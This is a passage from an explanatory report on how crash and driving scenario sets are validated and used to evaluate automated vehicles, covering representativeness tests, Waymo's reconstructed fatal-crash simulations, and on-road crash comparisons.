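| 3 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 18% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 (most severe) | 20% | 15% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The worst-bin statistic is 0.50 and the total is 0.155, so the set clearly fails both tests, mainly because of the severe bin. The severe and mildest bins are both off by five points, but the error in the mildest has only a quarter of the weight. Without the severe bin, the statistics would be 0.125 and 0.055, just over the limits. To meet the worst-bin limit, the severe bin would have to contain between 19 and 21 per cent of crashes, while the mildest could contain between 16 and 24 per cent.

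The researchers repeat the calculation for many pairs of distributions that fit the data, and the 95 per cent interval of each statistic must stay within its limit.

#### Three sets tested for an emergency braking study

Wu and colleagues drew 200 crashes from the 5,000 as a reference of realistic size and divided them into five bins of about 40 crashes each. An emergency braking system prevented 159 of the 200. The researchers tested the 866 PCM crashes without weighting, the same crashes weighted to match the reference's injury risk, and 7,888 crashes simulated with a driver model from BMW and its partners. Each cell gives the interval for the worst-bin statistic, followed by the interval for the total.

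| Measure | PCM, unweighted | PCM, weighted | BMW driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury risk | 0.48–0.58; 0.10–0.12 | 0.00–0.06; 0.00–0.01 | 0.26–0.41; 0.05–0.09 |
| Lead car's strongest deceleration | 0.02–0.05; 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.05; 0.01–0.02 | 0.22–0.30; 0.05–0.07 |
| Following car's strongest deceleration | 0.07–0.17; 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.09; 0.01–0.02 | 0.21–0.34; 0.07–0.08 |
| No-return time | 0.30–0.39; 0.07–0.08 | 0.00–0.05; 0.00–0.01 | 0.04–0.20; 0.01–0.05 |

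The unweighted PCM again passed only on the lead car's deceleration. The weighted version passed on all four measures, which suggests that weighting can adapt a database of injury crashes to a study of all crashes. But the match on injury risk follows directly from the weighting, and the match on the no-return time partly does too, because both measures rise with the closing speed. The following car's braking is a better test. It failed in 2025 but passed here with the same reconstructions. This time the reference included mild crashes, and errors mattered only in crashes where injuries remained despite the braking system, so the pass applies to this study.

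The crashes from the BMW model failed on every measure, with too few severe cases and too many in which the lead car braked hard. Wu and colleagues simulated each of the 5,000 reference situations 2,000 times, and only 651 situations produced any crash. If a situation ends in a crash once in 10,000 runs, there is an 82 per cent chance that 2,000 runs will contain none, so many situations may be missing by chance. They therefore do not conclude that the driver model is at fault.

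They also drew 1,000 new samples from the 5,000 crashes to see how often the test accepts a set that truly matches. It did so in 87 per cent of cases for the worst-bin statistic on injury risk, and in at least 99.7 per cent for every other statistic. This check does not measure how often the test accepts a set that it should reject.

Both versions of the method test one measure at a time. Wu and colleagues expect this to make them too strict, since each extra measure is another chance to fail. It can also make them too lenient. Suppose that, in real crashes, people are most likely to be injured in the lead cars that brake hardest. A generated set could pair hard braking with mild crashes instead and still pass both tests, because the distribution of each measure would be correct.

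### A score for sets drawn from ordinary driving

de Gelder and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing all the parameters of a scenario together. Their score, which they used to choose between ways of generating cut-ins and braking lead vehicles, builds on the *Wasserstein distance*. If each set is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. They first divide each parameter by its standard deviation, so that metres and seconds count alike.

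The formula is

score = distance to held-back cases + 0.25 × (distance to held-back cases − distance to fitting cases).

The second term penalizes copying. In an invented example with one parameter, the cut-ins used for fitting have gaps of 10, 20 and 30 m, and the held-back cut-ins have gaps of 13, 24 and 33 m.

| Generated gaps | Distance to held-back cases | Distance to fitting cases | Score |
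|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 m (copies) | 3.33 | 0 | 4.17 |
| 8, 21, 35 m (new cases) | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.50 |

Both sets are equally far from the held-back cases, but the copies score worse because they add no variety. In the real data on braking lead vehicles, copying scored 0.97 and the method based on four patterns scored 0.84.

De Gelder and colleagues chose the penalty's weight of 0.25 by experiment. They generated artificial data, for which they could estimate the true distance from 10,000 cases, and looked for the weight that made the score follow that distance most closely. The best values were about 0.21 for braking vehicles and 0.27 for cut-ins. With these weights, the correlation between score and true distance rose from 0.97 to 0.99 for braking vehicles and from 0.82 to 0.99 for cut-ins. The researchers do not yet know why 0.25 works, and suspect that the best value depends on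 the number of cases.

The score has no pass mark, so it can be used to rank generators but not to decide whether a set is good enough. It measures how closely a generated set resembles the recordings, so a set without emergency stops would score only slightly worse if the recordings contained hardly any. A good score supports using the set to represent everyday driving, but it is not evidence that the set represents crashes.

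### What rules and standards ask of scenario sets

Regulators increasingly expect makers of automated vehicles to base their safety arguments on scenarios. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles and the international standard ISO 34502 both rely on scenario-based evaluation. According to Wu, the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations is developing a method that combines scenarios with physical tests. The body emphasises that makers should use traceable assumptions and measure performance across defined operating conditions. Its working groups also want structured scenario databases and transparent validation.

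None of this is a test of representativeness. Wu (2026) notes that there are no standard criteria or regulatory guidance for assessing it, though this is a general remark about the field and not the result of a clause-by-clause review. The gap matters more for claims about how many injuries a system prevents than for safety assurance, including the driver benchmark in UN Regulation No. 157.

Until a rule fixes a reference and limits, the company or researcher making such a claim has to choose both. The 2025 comparison shows that a different choice of limits can easily reverse a verdict, so Wu and colleagues ask analysts to set the limits and the overall decision rule beforehand and to document their reasons. They also suggest adjusting or reweighting a set that fails. This is a sensible way to improve the set, but a pass after several rounds is weaker evidence that the set represents real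 crashes, because the analyst has fitted it to the test.

Wu recommends that a reference cover the relevant driving conditions, include near-crashes and mild crashes, and come with a statement of its known gaps. No such reference exists for most types of crash, so analysts can test only the measures for which they have data. They must set the limits by expert judgement or by simulating how much each error would change the result. Event data recorders could supply a reference for the cars' speeds in a left turn across oncoming traffic. Analysts usually could not test the gap that the turning driver accepted, because investigators rarely have the recorder files from both cars.

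## Putting an automated vehicle into the scenarios

An emergency braking system changes only the last second or two before a crash, so an analyst can leave the rest of the recorded drive as it was. An automated vehicle chooses its speed, its following distance and when to turn throughout the drive, so the analyst has to decide which road user to replace, when to start the simulation and how everyone else behaves.

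### Who starts the conflict and who responds

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) call the road user whose surprising action led to the crash the *initiator*, and the one who had to react to that action the *responder*. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the turning driver is usually the initiator, because other drivers expect them to wait. The roles describe the order of events and do not assign blame.

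Replacing the initiator with the automated vehicle tests whether it would make the same mistake, while replacing the responder tests how it handles someone else's mistake, which is usually harder.

The roles depend on which road users appear in the file. In the motorway crash described earlier, the car that cut in started the conflict but hit no other vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues always chose the initiator from the first two road users to collide. Under that rule, an analyst would have to pick the middle car as the initiator, for braking, or the rear car, for following too closely.

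### Timing the encounter

Suppose a driver is travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) in a 50 km/h zone, 100 m from a junction. Five seconds later the driver hits a car that ran a stop sign. An automated vehicle that starts from the same point but keeps to 50 km/h needs 7.2 seconds to reach the junction. By then the other car has gone, and the simulation shows an avoided crash although the automated vehicle never had to respond to anything.

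Scanlon and colleagues dealt with this problem by aligning the two vehicles:

1. Remove any evasive action by the driver to be replaced, and extend that driver's path as if the other vehicle were not there.
2. Find the place and moment at which the two paths overlap.
3. Let the automated vehicle drive the route alone, at the speed it would choose, and time its approach so that it reaches the same place at the same moment.
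4. Start the simulation so early that the other vehicle is still out of sensor range, then run both together.

In the example, the automated vehicle would be 69 m rather than 100 m from the junction five seconds before the crash. Alignment guarantees a conflict unless the vehicle acts to avoid it. The results therefore measure how well the vehicle handles such conflicts, but not how often it would encounter them.

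A Pre-Crash Matrix file covers five seconds, which is too short for putting an automated vehicle into the scenario. If the automated vehicle takes over where the file begins, it starts with the human driver's speed, lane and following distance. A vehicle that would have been travelling at 50 km/h but starts at the driver's 70 km/h needs 2.8 seconds, more than half the file, to slow down at a comfortable 2 m/s². Starting earlier avoids this error, but the engineer then has to assume what the other road users were doing before the file begins. A turning car may have waited at the junction for ten seconds or arrived at speed, and an automated vehicle might slow down in one case but not the other.

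### Replayed and reacting road users

The simplest way to simulate the other road users is to replay their recorded paths. This keeps the surprising action exactly as the expert reconstructed it, but the replayed road users cannot respond when the automated vehicle behaves differently from the recorded driver. Suppose a car follows 20 m behind the automated vehicle, both travelling at 15 m/s, and the automated vehicle slows at 2 m/s² for three seconds as a precaution. The human driver in the recording did not slow, so the replayed follower doesn't either. It hits the automated vehicle 4.8 seconds after the slowing began, a crash that almost any real driver would have prevented.

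Scanlon and colleagues also gave the other vehicle in each conflict a fixed path, without any evasive action, and called this generally conservative because real drivers often brake or swerve. This is usually true, but a fixed path can also make the test easier. For example, a replayed car turning left always completes the turn and clears the lane, while a real driver who suddenly notices the oncoming vehicle may stop halfway and block it.

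The alternative is to let a driver model control the other road users, so that they react to the automated vehicle. The result depends on the model. If the simulated follower always watches the road, it will stop behind almost any car, and the test cannot show that abrupt braking causes rear-end crashes. If the model is too cautious, the initiator may never start the conflict. A sensible compromise is to replay the initiator's surprising action and control everyone else with models that include realistic glances away from the road.

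### The fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, carried out the best-known study of this kind in 2021. Its researchers, Scanlon and colleagues, requested the records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They received material on 92 and excluded one because the road had since changed too much. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the other 91 without knowing that Waymo was the client or what the work was for.

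The researchers replaced only cars and other light vehicles, on mapped roads with a speed limit of 45 mph or less. This left 72 crashes. In some, they could replace each of the two vehicles in turn, which gave 91 simulations. They ran each simulation five times and counted the worst outcome.

| Type of crash | Initiator replaced: crashes avoided | Responder replaced: crashes avoided | Responder replaced: less severe | Responder replaced: unchanged |
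|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | – | – | – |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect result for the initiator is easier to achieve than it may seem, because many of the original drivers ran a red light, drifted off the road or turned without a sufficient gap. Any vehicle that reliably obeys signals, keeps its lane and waits for a gap passes these tests. Waymo's vehicle never needed an urgent manoeuvre.

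The responder simulations are more informative. Of the 32 crashes the vehicle avoided, it avoided 20 without braking harder than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) or steering sharply, so its earlier driving was enough. Starting the simulation in the last second or two before the crash would have left out most of this benefit. With only 39 cases, the true share of avoided crashes could plausibly be between 67 and 91 per cent.

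In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo vehicle, which was standing at a red light in one, starting to move on green in another and driving at a steady speed in the third. Waymo's announcement, *Replaying real life*, states that the vehicle avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which it was struck from behind. The four mitigated crashes all involved someone turning left across the Waymo vehicle's path, but the degree of mitigation varied widely. In one, its impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of a serious injury from 11 to 0.7 per cent. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48 to 37 per cent.

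Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they knew little about the surrounding traffic, so the simulated vehicle mostly had a clear view and an empty lane beside it. They also used one reconstruction per crash, although some crashes were avoided by small margins. The five runs reflected only the randomness in the software and the simulator. Varying the speeds and timings within each reconstruction's uncertainty would have been a harder test.

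### A model of an attentive driver

Some of the original drivers were drunk, and others may have been tired or distracted, so outperforming them is a low standard. In 2022 the Waymo researchers ran the same crashes with a reference model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes NIEON as a consistently attentive driver who does not exist in the human population.

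The model reacts once it has enough evidence that the other road user is doing something unexpected. Waymo fitted the reaction times to naturalistic driving data. After reacting, the model brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching that level in about 0.3 seconds, and can also swerve left or right.

Of the 39 responder cases, the researchers left out the three rear-end crashes and the 20 that Waymo's vehicle had avoided without an urgent manoeuvre. This left 16 conflicts:

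| | Waymo's vehicle | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Crashes remaining | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The model had not begun to brake or swerve before impact in three of its six crashes. The researchers attribute Waymo's lead mainly to earlier reactions, so the comparison depends heavily on the reaction times they gave the model. At 45 mph, reacting 0.3 seconds earlier gives a vehicle another 6 m to brake, which could change the outcome of a close case.

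The model also takes over only after Waymo's software has driven the approach, so both start each conflict at the same speed and position. This isolates the emergency response, as the researchers intended, but does not show whether an attentive person would have slowed down earlier and avoided the conflict. Starting at Waymo's speed can also put the model at a disadvantage. In one crash, the original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. The model started at the limit, as Waymo's software had, and its injury risk was slightly higher than the driver's.

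#### Objections to a company testing itself

In both studies, Waymo's employees set the rules, ran the company's software in its own simulator and chose the standard of comparison. They took some precautions. The reconstruction firm did not know the purpose of its work, the set included every crash that met the criteria, and the 2022 simulations assumed slow processing in every part of the software.

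These precautions do not cover the simulator, which reproduces the average performance of the sensors and so is unlikely to show the rare cases in which they miss a pedestrian. Reusing the crashes is also a concern, because Waymo considers any crash it learns of for its permanent collection of test scenarios, and engineers could improve later software on the same cases they use to assess it. Scanlon and colleagues warn against judging the system on this small set of crashes alone, because its design could become fitted to them. Outside researchers would need Waymo's simulator and software to repeat the work.

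### Results from the road

Waymo's vehicles have since driven far enough for a check that needs no reconstruction. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the company gives these figures:

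| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The expected numbers come from police reports and are corrected for unreported injury crashes. They are much less certain than Waymo's own counts, but an error in the correction could not explain differences of over 90 per cent.

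An independent IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the overall result. The researchers read the narratives of automated vehicles' crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, on a small sample. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the narratives.

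The road results broadly agree with the 2021 simulations, in which the only crashes the vehicle could not change were those where it was hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. That is still a larger reduction than a simulation with replayed following vehicles could predict. It suggests that smooth driving by the car in front prevents some of these crashes, though they could not match the human drivers by time of day, which may account for part of the difference.

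### Failures that human crashes do not contain

Human crash data contain the mistakes that people make, but Scanlon and colleagues point out that an automated vehicle may fail in other ways, and that human drivers may misread what it is about to do. Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes that led companies to stop their automated driving programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. Later, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which dragged and probably further injured the person. A scenario that stops at the first impact, as most do, would have ended before the Cruise vehicle made its most serious error.

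Crash reports show how the pattern of automated vehicles' crashes differs from that of human-driven vehicles. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, sorted 322 Californian crashes in automated mode into NHTSA's scenario types. In 32.6 per cent, a vehicle hit a stopped vehicle from behind, and the stopped vehicle was typically the automated one. Two other rear-end types, in which the follower was changing course or the lead vehicle was slowing, brought the rear-end total to 55 per cent. Only 17 crashes were between vehicles on crossing or turning paths at intersections, but 40 per cent of these caused at least moderate damage, compared with about 17 per cent of all crashes.

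Li and colleagues attributed 15 intersection crashes mainly to human drivers, nine of whom had run a stop sign or a red light. But they analysed only the human drivers' behaviour, so their method could not have found a fault in the automated vehicle.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in automated-vehicle crashes across all US operators with that in police-reported crashes of human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes involving left turns and similar turns across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that one struck them, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers. Automated vehicles were also much more often stationary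 at impact in some types of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, 65 per cent of automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 6 per cent of human-driven vehicles.

These are shares of crashes, not rates. If a fleet halved its left-turn crashes and cut all others by three quarters, the share of left turns would rise even though the fleet had become safer. The texts also come from the operators. Jang coded them with a language model, which identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end comparison.

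#### Scenarios from failure records

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) builds test scenarios from these federal crash reports instead of from human drivers' crashes. It groups 235 crashes into 20 clusters by road type, movements, work zones and narrative. A language model then writes one scenario for each cluster and adjusts most of them to bring the vehicles closer together. Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched the road, movements and work-zone status of their cluster.

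The vehicle under test followed a simple car-following rule, not a commercial driving system. It often hit the cones in work zones, although only 9 of the 235 crashes involved work zones. It also had side collisions when another car moved across its path. In one scenario it braked early and repeatedly sped up and slowed down even though the other car was far away.

The method filtered out the most common type of crash. Of the 1,911 reports with a readable narrative, Parashar and Fan kept only those in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, which excluded crashes with a stopped vehicle. They also told the language model to replace cases in which a careless driver hit the automated vehicle from behind, because they considered these irrelevant to testing its driving. They are probably right about cases in which the automated vehicle was waiting at a red light. But if it had just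 braked for no good reason, it may have contributed to the crash, and a test set without such cases cannot test for this.

### What ordinary driving adds

Because crash files cannot reveal false alarms, a vehicle that brakes for shadows could pass most tests built from them and still endanger the traffic behind it. For example, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h with another car 15 m behind might mistake a plastic bag for an obstacle and brake at 6 m/s² for one second. If the driver behind reacts within 1.5 seconds and also brakes at 6 m/s², the cars stay at least 6 m apart, but if that driver looks away for three seconds, they collide at a closing speed of 22 km/h.

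To find needless braking, engineers can put the automated vehicle into recordings of uneventful traffic, for which drone recordings are well suited, and count how often it brakes where the human driver did not. Researchers have counted false activations of emergency braking in much the same way. Once the automated vehicle departs from the recorded path, the cars behind it have to react, so their simulated drivers need the glance behavior and following distances measured in studies such as SHRP 2.

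The evidence on whether needless braking already causes crashes is mixed. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites an analysis in which automated vehicles were more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in automated mode than when a person drove them. Jang compared how often vehicles were stationary when hit from behind and found no sign of abrupt braking, since 52 per cent of the automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 65 per cent of human-driven cars. This is weak evidence of smooth driving, because a vehicle that brakes sharply may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

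An automated vehicle can also surprise other drivers without braking hard. Li and colleagues found a group of crashes in which a driver hit an automated vehicle that had stopped to give way before turning right. The drivers behind may have been watching for a gap in the traffic and assumed that the car in front had gone. Naturalistic recordings show which gaps people usually accept, so an engineer can check whether the automated vehicle regularly waits through gaps that nearly every human driver would take. However, recordings of people driving among other people can't show how they behave around a car with nobody at the wheel, so engineers also need the recordings that automated fleets make of the traffic around them.
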